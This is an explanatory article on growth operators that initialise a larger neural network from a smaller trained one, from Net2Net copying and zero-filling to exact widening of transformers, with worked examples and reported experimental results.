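# Growing larger neural networks from smaller trained ones, and what the larger network inherits

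## What it means to grow a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for weights that make the function useful. Growing a trained network means using its weights to compute the starting weights of a larger one. The smaller network is the parent, the larger one is the child, and the rule for computing the child's starting weights from the parent's is a growth operator. The child is then trained further, which is called continued training. Engineers mostly grow networks to save computing time, and researchers have studied this saving much more than how much of the parent remains in the child after continued training.

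### One small network

A small example network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In this example, the hidden units use ReLU, all the biases are zero, the first hidden unit has the weights 1 and −1, and the second has the weights −1 and 2. The output unit just adds 2 times the first hidden unit's output to 5 times the second's. For the inputs 3 and 1, the hidden units' sums are 2 and −1, ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and the network's output is 2 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 4.

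Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and a hidden layer lies between the inputs and the output. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. The example has nine parameters, of which six are weights and three are biases. Widening its hidden layer from two units to four brings the total to 17, while adding a second hidden layer of two units instead brings it to 15. The growth factor is the child's parameter count divided by the parent's, which is about 1.9 for the wider network and 1.7 for the deeper one.

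Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. If the right answer for the inputs 3 and 1 is 5, the network is off by 1, and a common loss squares that difference. The training procedure calculates how the loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next examples. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) defines the loss for this task as the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth gives a loss of 4.6.

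### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, in *Attention Is All You Need*, built for machine translation. An embedding table first turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, which in their base model is 512 numbers long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six to read the source sentence and six to write the translation. (A transformer "layer" is a bundle of smaller networks, so the word covers more than it did in the example above.)

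Every such layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each position, it compares a query vector with the key vectors of other positions, and the better a key matches, the more of that position's value vector it adds in. Several attention heads do this in parallel with different weights. The base model has eight heads, each producing 64 numbers, which together make 512 again. The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It is a larger version of the small network above, with 512 inputs, 2,048 hidden units and 512 outputs.

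Two other seemingly minor parts cause much of the trouble in growing a network. The first is the residual connection, which adds a block's output to its input. A block that outputs zeros therefore changes nothing, so an engineer can add one without changing what the network computes. But vectors must have the same length to be added, so an engineer who widens the main vector must simultaneously widen the embedding and every block that reads from or writes to that vector.

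Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. RMSNorm, the variant common in large language models, divides each entry by the square root of the mean of the squared entries, which depends on the vector's width. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.5, but appending two zeros lowers it to 2.5. Padding with zeros therefore changes the normalised values of the original entries unless the growth operator compensates.

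Gesmundo and Maile (2023), in *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, list six sizes that can be increased independently: the number of hidden units in the feed-forward block, the number of heads, the length of the value vectors, the length of the queries and keys, the length of the main vector, and the number of layers. Some of these increases add more weights than others. In the 2017 base Transformer, the matrices of one encoder layer hold about 3.1 million weights, two thirds of them in the feed-forward block. Doubling every width quadruples the number of weights in each layer, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total across layers.

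### Three ways to a larger model

As Gesmundo and Maile describe, the general practice is to train a larger model from scratch, starting from random weights. Wang, Panda and colleagues (2023) call this wasteful in *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training*, because the new model is often just a scaled-up version of an existing one.

Distillation uses the existing model as a teacher. The student, which usually starts from random weights, trains to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, usually alongside the ordinary loss on the real text. People mostly use it to make small models from large ones, and the evidence for the opposite direction is mixed. Lu and Liu trained a student of 1.7 billion parameters under 24 different teachers. One with 0.7 billion parameters and less training than the student raised its average benchmark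 accuracy by 1.3% relative to ordinary training, while slightly worsening its predictions on held-out text of the kind it had trained on. The weakest teachers made the student worse on every measure. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Late-to-Early Training*, tried distillation from much smaller teachers and got average accuracies of 41.4% against 41.6% for ordinary training at 1.4 billion parameters, and 42.2% against 43.3% at 7 billion. The smaller of those gaps is probably noise. Still, a teacher far below its student's size looks like a poor bet for plain distillation. (A different use of the small model, which guided the early layers of the large one and then faded out, did beat ordinary training in the same experiments.)

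Growth reuses the parent's weights. The operator runs once, before continued training begins, and the parent is not needed after that, whereas a teacher has to process the training text for as long as distillation lasts. Growth is more restrictive in that it requires access to the parent's weights and a child whose architecture fits them, which Zhao and colleagues give as a reason to look for another method. Distillation needs only the teacher's outputs and, in its plain form, a shared vocabulary. *Chain-of-Models Pre-Training* (2026) combines the two approaches by passing both weights and internal features from smaller vision models to larger ones along a chain. Older papers on growth use "teacher" and "student" for the parent and the child.

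Growing a trained network becomes more appealing as training gets more expensive. Zhao and colleagues cite about 72,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100 chips to train a model with 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

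Larger models need more compute per example and more data, so the compute needed for training rises roughly with the square of model size, as Gesmundo and Maile note. A parent half the child's size therefore takes about a quarter as much compute to train, and no extra compute if it already exists.

How much growth could save overall is less clear. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion the company spent on R&D compute in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A method that shortens only the final run would leave most of that spending unchanged. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), whose *Net2Net* made growth operators popular, aimed to speed up the experiments. An engineer trying one design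 after another could start each from the best network so far, instead of spending up to a month training it from scratch.

### From frozen units to trainable ones

The idea is older than that. *Net2Net*'s main forerunner is cascade-correlation, which Fahlman and Lebiere (1990), in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, proposed as a cure for slow training, and which *GradMax* (2022) describes as, to its authors' knowledge, the first algorithm to grow a network during training. It begins with no hidden units at all. When the error stops falling, the algorithm trains a candidate unit off to one side until its output correlates as strongly as possible with the remaining error, connects it, freezes its incoming weights for good, and retrains only the weights that lead to the output. On a benchmark of two interlocking spirals, Fahlman and Lebiere needed 1,700 passes through the data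 on average, against 8,000 for the best earlier result. Chen and colleagues later objected that such a network goes through a temporary period of poor performance after each addition, until the new part has adapted, and that frozen units can never adjust to their new neighbours. (Fahlman and Lebiere report no such dip themselves, and training the candidate beforehand ought to limit it.)

A recent experiment supports the complaint about freezing. Kong and Sutton (2026), in *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning*, trained networks on a long series of image-classification tasks, adding one randomly initialised unit per task. Accuracy on new tasks declined over the series when the old units were frozen, but not when every connection remained trainable. The networks were tiny, and the experiment measured only how well they learned the current task, not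 how much they retained of earlier ones.

In cascade-correlation, the larger network clearly inherits the old feature detectors, because it keeps them with their incoming weights unchanged. Fahlman and Lebiere count it as an advantage that a detector, once built, is "never cannibalized". Modern growth methods let continued training change every weight because this gives better results, but once that training begins, nothing protects what the larger network inherited.

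### What a child might inherit

To say that a child inherits something from its parent could mean that it computes the same function. Chen and colleagues write the condition as

f(x; θ) = g(x; θ′) for every input x,

where f is the parent with its weights θ, and g is the child with its starting weights θ′. A growth operator that meets this condition is function-preserving. Whether it does is a matter of algebra, and no experiment is needed beyond a check for rounding errors. The condition is also very broad. It covers the parent's mistakes and biases along with its skills, and if the parent refuses some request, the child at that moment refuses it too.

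Inheritance could also mean that the parent's weights remain recognisable in the child, for example as copied rows of a matrix or as whole layers that still resemble the originals after continued training. The child can inherit structure in this sense without computing the same function as its parent. Repeating a trained layer, for instance, keeps its weights exactly but usually changes what the network computes.

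The third sense, the inheritance of dispositions, matters most to anyone worried about how a model behaves. A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way, such as refusing a kind of request or favouring an answer. It counts as inherited only if it lasts through continued training and the larger network has it because of the parent.

It is tempting to think that an exact copy of the function settles the matter of dispositions. It doesn't, because the equation constrains only the starting weights, and the first update already breaks it. Nor does the child have to move as the parent would have moved. Consider two networks with one input x, one hidden unit and no biases, so that the output is v × ReLU(w × x). One has w = 2 and v = 3, the other w = 6 and v = 1. They compute the same function, 6x for positive x and zero otherwise. Now train both for one step on the same example,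 where the input is 1 and the right answer is 5, with squared error and a step size of 0.01:

| | Output before | w after | v after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2, v = 3 | 6 | 1.94 | 2.96 | 5.74 |
| w = 6, v = 1 | 6 | 5.98 | 0.88 | 5.26 |

The two networks give the same output for every input until both are trained on the same single example, after which their outputs differ. Similarly, a child network computes the same function as its parent but with different weights.

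The larger network can also forget what its parent learned, because the loss measures errors only on the data used in continued training. Suppose the parent declined to answer questions about drug doses and the new data contain no such questions. Updates made for other reasons shift the weights behind that habit, and the loss doesn't penalize the change. If the new data contradict the habit, training works against it directly. Researchers call severe forgetting of earlier learning, when a network trains on something new, catastrophic forgetting.

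The starting point still matters. A child that begins with exactly its parent's behaviour, and then trains briefly and gently on similar data, may well keep most of that behaviour. People sometimes take inheritance for granted on roughly these grounds. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026), which computes a small transformer's weights from a large one's, warns that the converted model inherits the original's "biases and failure modes". That is a sensible reason to evaluate such a model before using it, but the warning is a caution in an impact statement rather than a measured result, and it concerns shrinking a network rather than growing one.

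Measuring inheritance requires more than finding the same disposition in parent and child, because the child may have learned it from its own training data. One useful comparison is with a network of the child's size trained from scratch on the same data. If that network also acquires the disposition, the parent's weights need not have contributed anything. Another is with the parent itself, kept at its original size and given the same continued training. If the parent loses the disposition as quickly as the child does, the loss is due to the training rather than the growth.

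## Widening and deepening a simple network without changing its output

Chen and colleagues' *Net2Net* introduced two growth operators that meet the condition f(x; θ) = g(x; θ′) for every input x. Net2WiderNet adds units to a layer, and Net2DeeperNet adds a layer. Both are easiest to follow in a network without normalisation or attention. A matrix holds the weights between each pair of adjacent layers, and φ is the fixed function, such as ReLU, that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs.

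### Copying units

To widen a layer from n units to q, Net2WiderNet first gives every unit of the wider layer a source in the old one. Units 1 to n have themselves as their source. Each extra unit gets a source at random from the original n, and several extra units may draw the same one. Write s(j) for the source of unit j, and c(j) for the number of units in the wider layer that share that source, including j itself. If W holds the weights into the old layer and V the weights out of it, the child's weights are

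W′[k, j] = W[k, s(j)]

V′[j, h] = V[s(j), h] / c(j)

where k is a unit in the layer below and h a unit in the layer above. A copy has the same incoming weights as its source, so it produces the same value for every input. Each of the c copies then passes on one c-th of the original contribution, and the layer above receives the same sums as before. (Anyone looking up the formula should use the version from the ICLR 2016 conference. In their first version, Chen and colleagues print the mapping backwards, from old units to new ones. The boxed algorithm in the conference version has a slip of its own and divides by the count for the wrong unit.)

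Suppose two hidden units produce the values 2 and 3, and their outgoing weights are 4 and 6. The output is 2 × 4 + 3 × 6 = 26. If we add a copy of the second unit and give the original and the copy outgoing weights of 3 each, the output is 2 × 4 + 3 × 3 + 3 × 3, which is still 26. If another input produces hidden values of 1 and 5, both networks output 34.

An engineer can widen all the hidden layers at once. Each weight between two widened layers is then the weight between the corresponding units in the original network, divided by the number of times that input unit appears in the widened layer. Other parts of the network have to follow the same mapping. Batch normalisation, for instance, multiplies each unit's value by a learned number, so a copied unit needs the same number as its original to produce the same output. Chen and colleagues worked out such rules by hand for the image-recognition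 network they used.

Copying works for any φ that acts on each unit separately, because a copy receives the same sum as the original unit and so outputs the same value. *Network Morphism* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2016) states that Net2Net can widen only networks with piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU. The algebra doesn't require this restriction, and *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (Painter, 2024) doesn't list it.

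### Why identical copies stay identical

The trouble starts when training resumes. Suppose that in the example both inputs are 1, the second hidden unit has incoming weights 1 and 2 (hence its value of 3), and the right answer is 25 instead of 26. With squared error, the loss rises by about 2 × (26 − 25) = 2 for each unit of increase in the output. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. For a copy with outgoing weight v and summed input z, it is

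incoming weight from input k: 2 × v × φ′(z) × x[k]

outgoing weight: 2 × φ(z)

where φ′(z) is the slope of φ at z, which for ReLU is 1 whenever z is positive. Two copies with an outgoing weight of 3 both get a gradient of 6 for every one of these weights. With a step size of 0.01, training subtracts 0.06 from each. The copies are still identical afterwards, so the same argument applies to the next step and to every step after it. The child has three hidden units and can still represent only what a network with two could.

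One way out is to divide the original outgoing weight of 6 unequally, into 2 and 4. The output is 2 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 26, exactly as before, but the copies now move apart:

| | Incoming weights after one step | Outgoing weight after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split, either copy | 0.94 and 1.94 | 2.94 |
| Unequal split, copy that started with 2 | 0.96 and 1.96 | 1.94 |
| Unequal split, copy that started with 4 | 0.92 and 1.92 | 3.94 |

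Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) prove the general rule behind these numbers in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*. The gradient of a copied incoming weight is the parent's gradient times that copy's share of the outgoing weight. Each outgoing weight has the same gradient as the parent's. In the example, the parent's incoming gradient would have been 12, so equal shares give 6 and 6, and shares of one third and two thirds give 4 and 8. The parent would have moved to incoming weights of 0.88 and 1.88. So even if the copies stay identical to each other, the child follows a different training path from its parent.

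Chen and colleagues instead add small random numbers to the weights of every copy except the first. This noise makes the child only approximately equal to its parent and slightly worsens its performance at the start. They skip the noise when training uses dropout, which already treats the copies differently because it switches off random units at each step. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) describes noise as an optional part of widening a language model, kept small enough that the function barely changes. Wang, Su and colleagues object in *LEMON* (2023) that a method meant to lose nothing shouldn't begin by damaging the network, so they use unequal splits.

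An unequal split can fail when the parent has finished learning. If the right answer in the example were 26, the error would be zero and so would every gradient, however the engineer had divided the 6. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* that if the parent's gradient over its training data is zero, copying a unit with any split gives a child whose gradient is also zero.

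Noise may still help in that case. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units to a true minimum of its loss. Splitting one unit into equal copies turned that minimum into a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. A little noise can therefore start the descent, but not always. *Steepest Descent Neural Architecture Optimization* (2020) describes "splitting stable" units, whose copies return to the original unit's weights under gradient descent after being moved slightly. All this probably matters less in practice than in theory, since engineers rarely train a large network until its gradient vanishes, and the gradient on a small batch of examples is almost never exactly zero.

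Unequal copies should separate more slowly under Adam, a common training algorithm for language models, than they do in the table. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which mostly cancels a steady ratio between the copies' gradients, such as 4 to 8.

### Filling with zeros

Wei and colleagues widen a layer without copying anything. They leave the old weights alone and require that the new units together contribute nothing to the layer above. If A holds the weights into the new units and B the weights out of them, and φ is left aside for the moment, the condition is

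B · A = 0

They solve it by setting one block to zero and filling the other with random numbers. In the example, a third hidden unit might have incoming weights of 1 and −0.5, which give it a value of 0.5, and an outgoing weight of zero. The output is still 26. If the right answer is 25, the outgoing weight has a gradient of 2 × 0.5 = 1 and moves to −0.01. The incoming weights don't change on this first step, because their gradient is multiplied by the outgoing weight, which is still zero. They start to change on the second step. If both blocks were zero, a new ReLU unit would never learn.

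Which block to set to zero depends on φ. If a new unit's outgoing weights are zero, it has no effect on the output, whatever value it produces. Zero incoming weights have the same result only if φ(0) = 0, which rules out the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns 0 into 0.5. ReLU meets this condition but has a corner at zero, so its slope there is a matter of convention. Common software sets that slope to 0, so a unit with zero incoming weights would get no gradient. *GradMax* used zero incoming weights in its experiments and therefore changed the slope at zero to 1. The paper also warns that batch normalisation can cause large jumps in the weights when all of a unit's inputs are zero, because the normalisation divides by a number close to zero.

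Sareen and colleagues say that only two exact ways to add units work for an arbitrary activation function φ. An engineer can copy a unit and divide its outgoing weights between the copies, or add units whose outgoing weights sum to zero. The simplest case of the second method is a single unit with zero outgoing weights. Painter instead adds pairs of units with the same random incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, such as 5 and −5, so their contributions cancel. The gradients for their incoming weights have opposite signs, so those weights become different on the first training step. ReLU allows a third method because halving its input halves its output. An engineer can copy a unit, halve the incoming weights of both copies, and give each the full outgoing weight.

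A copied unit starts with a useful feature that the network already has, while a zero-filled unit starts with a random feature that is probably useless but new. Zero-filling also leaves all of the parent's weights unchanged, but copying divides some of the outgoing ones.

Painter compared the results by eye in a small image network whose first layer had 16 filters, units that respond to small patterns such as edges. Painter added 16 more by each method and trained the network until it stopped improving. The original filters tended to remain visible in the larger set. Copied filters often kept the orientation of their source but came to respond to different colours, so a detector of pink and green edges might become one for blue and orange. Zero-filled filters tended to stay noisy or small. Painter suspects that when the parent network already classifies most of its training images correctly,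 the remaining signal is too faint for the new units to learn from.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SPARKLING*, provide a larger comparison. They trained a language model with 2.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, widened it, and trained it on another 100 billion. The model was a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small feed-forward blocks, and the widening doubled the number of hidden units in those blocks. All four growth methods below leave the output unchanged at the moment of growth:

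| Model | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Never widened | 2.3673 |
| Copies, equal split | 2.3276 |
| Copies, equal split, with opposite changes that cancel out | 2.3256 |
| Copies, split 1 to 2 | 2.3180 |
| Zero incoming weights, copied outgoing weights | 2.3165 |
| Full width from scratch | 2.3096 |

Equal copies did worst of the four, and an unequal split closed most of the gap between equal copies and zero-filling. A gap of one or two thousandths, like the one between the 1 to 2 split and zero-filling, is too small to rank methods by. Yu and colleagues also found that copying did as well as zero-filling once they treated the copies differently in the optimizer.

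In the table, the model with equal copies did 0.04 better than the model that was never widened, which is odd because copies that stay identical can't represent anything the narrower model couldn't. Perhaps rounding errors made some copies differ. The widening may also have helped by changing how fast the network trains, since the sum of two outgoing weights that move together changes twice as fast as a single weight.

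### Adding a layer

Net2DeeperNet replaces a layer that computes φ(W · h) with two layers that compute φ(U · φ(W · h)). The new matrix U starts as the identity matrix, so each new unit receives the value of exactly one unit below it. In the example, the new layer receives the values 2 and 3, ReLU does not change them because they are positive, and the output is still 26.

For this to work, applying φ twice must give the same result as applying it once. ReLU meets that condition because its output is never negative. The sigmoid doesn't, because it turns 0 into 0.5 and then 0.5 into about 0.62. Chen and colleagues note that no other weights would help, since a sigmoid layer can't represent the identity over the required range.

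Noise is unnecessary here because the new units have different values from the start. The first training step also changes zeros in U. If the right answer in the example is 25, the weight from the first old unit to the second new one has a gradient of 2 × 6 × 2 = 24, and a step size of 0.01 changes it from 0 to −0.24. The identity matrix makes the new layer the same width as the one below, but Net2WiderNet can widen it afterwards.

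During training, batch normalisation subtracts from each unit's value its mean over the current batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. A new layer that includes this step is an identity only if the scale and offset undo the normalisation. Chen and colleagues therefore run training data through the network to estimate each unit's mean and standard deviation, then use the mean as the offset and the standard deviation as the scale. Painter points out that the layer can match the identity only on average, because the statistics vary from batch to batch.

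Wei and colleagues treat the identity layer as one answer to a more general question. Leave φ aside again, and suppose that an engineer wants to replace a layer with matrix G by two layers with matrices F₁ and F₂. The function stays the same if

G = F₂ · F₁

which they call the network morphism equation. Net2DeeperNet's solution is F₁ = G and F₂ = the identity. With a single weight of 6, that corresponds to multiplying by 6 and then by 1, but multiplying by 2 and then by 3 would do as well. Wei and colleagues dislike the identity because nearly all its entries are zero and the rest are out of scale with trained weights. Their algorithm fills both matrices with random numbers, then holds one fixed while it solves for the other, and repeats until the product equals G. They show that this succeeds if the new matrices have enough entries.

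That leaves the function between the two new layers. Wei and colleagues replace it with a mixture,

φₐ(x) = (1 − a) × φ(x) + a × x

and start with a = 1, where the mixture passes every value through unchanged. Training then adjusts a along with the weights. This makes exact deepening possible for the sigmoid and similar functions. The cost is that two layers with nothing nonlinear between them can do no more than one, so the extra depth is of no use until a moves away from 1.

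### The first experiments

Chen and colleagues tested their operators by training the Inception network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They first trained a narrower parent, in which most of the narrowed layers had 30% of the usual number of parameters, and then widened it to the standard size. The child reached its final accuracy after about 3 million batches, while a network trained from scratch needed about 5 million to reach the same accuracy. That is roughly 40% fewer batches, not counting those used to train the parent. Children trained more slowly when the parent was widened with random units, which change its function, than with copied ones. The child trained best with an initial learning rate (the step size) about a tenth of the parent's.

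Deepened networks also reached good accuracy much faster than networks trained from scratch. Chen and colleagues then enlarged a standard Inception network beyond its usual size, and the deeper version classified 78.5% of the validation images correctly, a record at the time. This shows that growth can produce a very good network, but they didn't have the resources to train the same design from scratch, so they couldn't test whether growth had made it more accurate.

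They had also tried to transfer knowledge without copying weights, by training a randomly initialised network to predict the hidden values of a smaller one. This gave no worthwhile speed-up, so they turned to operators that preserve the smaller network's function.

Wei and colleagues compared their method with Net2Net on three sets of images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet. The figures are accuracies after continued training:

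| Change to the network | Parent | Child, Net2Net | Child, network morphism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: add a hidden layer of 50 units | 92.29% | 94% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10: deepen twice in succession | 78.15% | 81.99% | 82.43% |
| CIFAR-10: double the width of some layers | 82.81% | 82.70% | 83.09% |
| ImageNet: add three layers to VGG16 | 67.30% | not tested | 69.14% |

Except on MNIST, the two methods differ by less than half a percentage point. The most striking result in 2016 was for VGG16, a well-known network with 16 layers. Wei and colleagues grew and retrained it within five days, compared with the two to three months it takes to train VGG16 from scratch on one graphics processor. They call this a speed-up of about 15 times. But their larger network started from a trained VGG16, so anyone without one would first have to spend those months training it.

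The gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues had first adapted the parent, VGG16, to images of a single size, which lowered its accuracy from 68.35% to 67.30%. The deeper network reached 69.14%, but they report no test in which the parent kept its 16 layers and trained for the same five days, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the extra layers.

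Painter later compared the methods and found hardly any difference in final accuracy. Painter widened a small network for CIFAR-10 and trained every version until it stopped improving. Copying reached 69.6%, zero-filling 69.8%, cancelling pairs 69.9%, and training from scratch 69.9%. Padding with random units, the only form of growth in the test that changes the parent's function, reached 70.2%. The copying test used a network without residual connections, so its score isn't strictly comparable. In a network this small, preserving the function when widening seems to have had no effect on final accuracy.

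It mattered more whether the parent had overfit, meaning that it had learned its training images too closely to do well on new ones. When Painter let this happen, the child barely improved on the parent, and a network of the child's size trained from scratch overtook both. Sareen and colleagues' rule that the gradients of the copied weights are fractions of the parent's gradients suggests why. A parent that already gets nearly all its training images right has very small gradients, so those of the copied weights are even smaller.

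## Exact growth in transformers

Widening one layer of a simple network requires adjusting only the layer above it. A transformer is harder to widen because its residual connections make every layer share the same main vector, its attention heads compare whole vectors, and its normalisation steps depend on every entry of the vector they rescale.

### Residual connections and heads

Each block of a transformer adds its output to the main vector. Suppose the embedding table supplies (3, 4) and the first block adds (1, 2), which gives (4, 6). An engineer widens everything to three entries, but copies the second entry in the embedding table and the first entry in the block's output. The sum becomes (3, 4, 4) + (1, 2, 1) = (4, 6, 5). The 5 matches neither entry of the parent's vector, so the layers above no longer compute what the parent's layers did. If the engineer copies the second entry in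 both places, the sum is (4, 6, 6), and the third entry correctly matches the second.

*bert2BERT* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a rule. Every matrix that reads from or writes to the main vector must use the same mapping from the vector's new entries to its old ones. Every block does both, so one mapping has to serve the whole network.

Engineers have more freedom inside a block, because a feed-forward block's hidden units and an attention block's heads feed only into that block's output matrix. They can therefore add units or heads to one layer without changing the other layers. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) points out that new heads, like new units, don't affect the network's output if their outgoing weights are zero.

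An attention head scores each key against the query, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Copying a single entry of the query and key would change every score, so engineers copy whole heads instead. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, for instance, keeps the copied query, key and value weights unchanged and divides only the weights leading out of the head by the number of copies.

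An engineer can also lengthen each head's query and key vectors, but must then correct the attention scores. A score is the dot product of the query and key divided by the square root of their length (the number of entries in each). For the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1), the score is 5/√2, or about 3.5. Repeating both vectors doubles the product to 10 but raises the divisor only to √4, so the score becomes 5. Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Smart*, cancel this increase by multiplying the query weights by √(old length/new length). Gesmundo and Maile fill the new key entries with zeros. The product then stays at 5 while the divisor still grows, so they scale up the key weights to compensate.

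The correction matters because softmax exaggerates differences between scores. If one of two keys scores 1 point higher than the other, it gets 73% of the attention, but after an uncorrected doubling it would get 80%.

### What normalisation allows

RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square. LayerNorm, which BERT and the early GPT models use, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Both then multiply each entry by a learned scale, and LayerNorm also adds a learned offset. Here is what several ways of widening do to the vector (3, 4):

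| Vector | Root mean square | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the parent's | 3.54 | 3.5 | 0.50 |
| (3, 4, 3, 4) | 3.54 | 3.5 | 0.50 |
| (3, 4, 4) | 3.70 | 3.67 | 0.47 |
| (3, 4, 0, 0) | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.79 |
| (3, 4, 3.5) | 3.52 | 3.5 | 0.41 |

Repeating the whole vector changes nothing, so both kinds of normalisation give each copy the value it had in the parent.

Padding a vector with zeros leaves its sum of squares unchanged, so its root mean square shrinks by a factor that depends only on the old and new widths. RMSNorm turns the parent's 3 into 3/3.54 = 0.85, but it turns the padded vector's 3 into 3/2.5 = 1.2. Gesmundo and Maile correct this by multiplying the learned scale by √(old width/new width), here √(2/4) = 0.71, which brings 1.2 back to 0.85.

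No such constant exists for (3, 4, 4). Copying the second entry raises the root mean square by about 5%. But if another token's vector is (4, 3) in the parent, it becomes (4, 3, 3) in the child, and the root mean square falls by about 5%. A fixed scale can't undo both changes, so exact growth requires filling the extra entry with something else.

Zeros won't do for LayerNorm, because they shift the mean. Wang, Su and colleagues solve this in *LEMON* by filling the extra entries with the mean of the others, as in the last row of the table. LayerNorm turns (3, 4, 3.5) into (−1.22, 1.22, 0). Multiplying by √(2/3) gives (−1, 1, 0), which is the parent's normalised vector followed by a zero. (LayerNorm also adds a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. For strict exactness, that constant has to shrink by the factor 2/3 too.)

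The extra entry has to equal the mean at every layer, so Wang, Su and colleagues set the extra weights in the embedding table and in each block's output matrix to the average of the existing ones. Residual connections only add vectors, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the extra entry still equals the mean after each addition.

This works in pre-norm transformers, which normalise only what enters each block. The original transformer and BERT are post-norm, so they normalise the main vector after every addition. In a post-norm network, the extra entry comes out of the first normalisation as a zero and stays in the main vector, but the method works only if the entry equals the mean when it enters the next normalisation. Wang, Su and colleagues can therefore grow a post-norm transformer exactly only if the new width is a whole multiple of the old one. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025)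 also discusses the difference between pre-norm and post-norm networks in connection with growth.

### Growing BERT and GPT

BERT is a language model from 2018 that learns by filling in words hidden from a text. Its base version has 12 layers, a main vector of 768 entries and 110 million parameters. Chen, Yin and colleagues grew networks of this size from smaller BERTs. Their function-preserving initialisation applies Net2Net's copying rule to every matrix and copies heads whole. They checked it by measuring the loss before any continued training:

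| | Width 384 to 768 | Width 512 to 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1.89 | 1.67 |
| Child, function-preserving initialisation | 1.89 | 1.70 |
| Child, parent's weights plus random ones | 9.05 | 6.45 |
| Child, all weights random | 10.40 | 10.42 |

The 0.03 in the second column comes from the (3, 4, 4) problem, which Chen, Yin and colleagues judged too small to matter. In the third row, keeping all of the parent's weights and setting the rest at random destroys most of what the parent could do.

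They then deliberately gave up exactness. In their next method, advanced knowledge initialisation, each layer of the child keeps the units and heads of the corresponding parent layer, but takes its additional ones from the parent's next layer up. The extra heads in layer 3, for example, come from layer 4. Adjacent layers tend to do similar things, so the copied parts should fit in reasonably well. They also aren't duplicates of parts already in the layer, so they avoid the symmetry that can keep duplicates identical during training. Copying from the layer below worked less well.

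The last part of the method is training in two stages. The child's bottom 3, 6, 9 and 12 layers form four nested networks. In the first stage, which covers the first 5 of 40 passes through the data, each step trains one of these networks, chosen at random. The step takes little compute because it updates only that network's top three layers and the shared output layer. The second stage is ordinary training of the whole network.

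The table gives the computation saved compared with training BERT from scratch. The parent for the last four rows had 12 layers, a width of 512 and 54 million parameters.

| Method | Saving |
|---|---|
| MSLT (deepens a shallow network in steps) | 10.7% |
| StackBERT (also deepens in steps) | 24.3% |
| Parent's weights plus random ones | 12.2% |
| Function-preserving initialisation | 30.4% |
| Advanced knowledge initialisation | 38.4% |
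| The same, with two-stage training | 45.2% |

The finished models scored about the same on language tasks as the one trained from scratch (85.7 on average for the last row, against 85.5). A longer first stage of 20 passes cut the saving to 25.4% and the score to 84.3, perhaps by destroying some of what the child had inherited.

Advanced knowledge initialisation beat the exact method despite starting training with a higher loss than even the child with random filler. A low starting loss is evidently a poor guide to how fast a network will learn.

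The savings don't count the computation used to train the parent. A parent with half the parameters, trained on the same data for as many steps, would use roughly half the computation of the larger model, which is as much as the best method saves. StackBERT and MSLT start without a trained network, so their figures presumably include the small network's training, and the comparison overstates *bert2BERT*'s advantage.

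With a smaller parent of 6 layers and 35 million parameters, the full method saved 23.9%, while the child with random filler saved nothing. For a 12-layer GPT model widened from 512 to 768, advanced knowledge initialisation alone saved 47%. On two test sets, the resulting model predicted text slightly better than the one trained from scratch, and on a third it did slightly worse.

### Cloning modern language models

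HyperCloning, the method in *Scaling Smart*, extends exact widening to the decoder-style language models that are now standard. It avoids the normalisation problem by only ever repeating the whole main vector. If W is a matrix of the parent that reads from the main vector and writes to it, the doubled network uses

[ W/2  W/2 ]
[ W/2  W/2 ]

Each half of the output is W/2 times the vector plus W/2 times its copy, which equals the original output, W times the vector. The larger network repeats the biases and normalisation scales. It must also repeat the position signal, so that each copy of a vector gets the one the original would have had.

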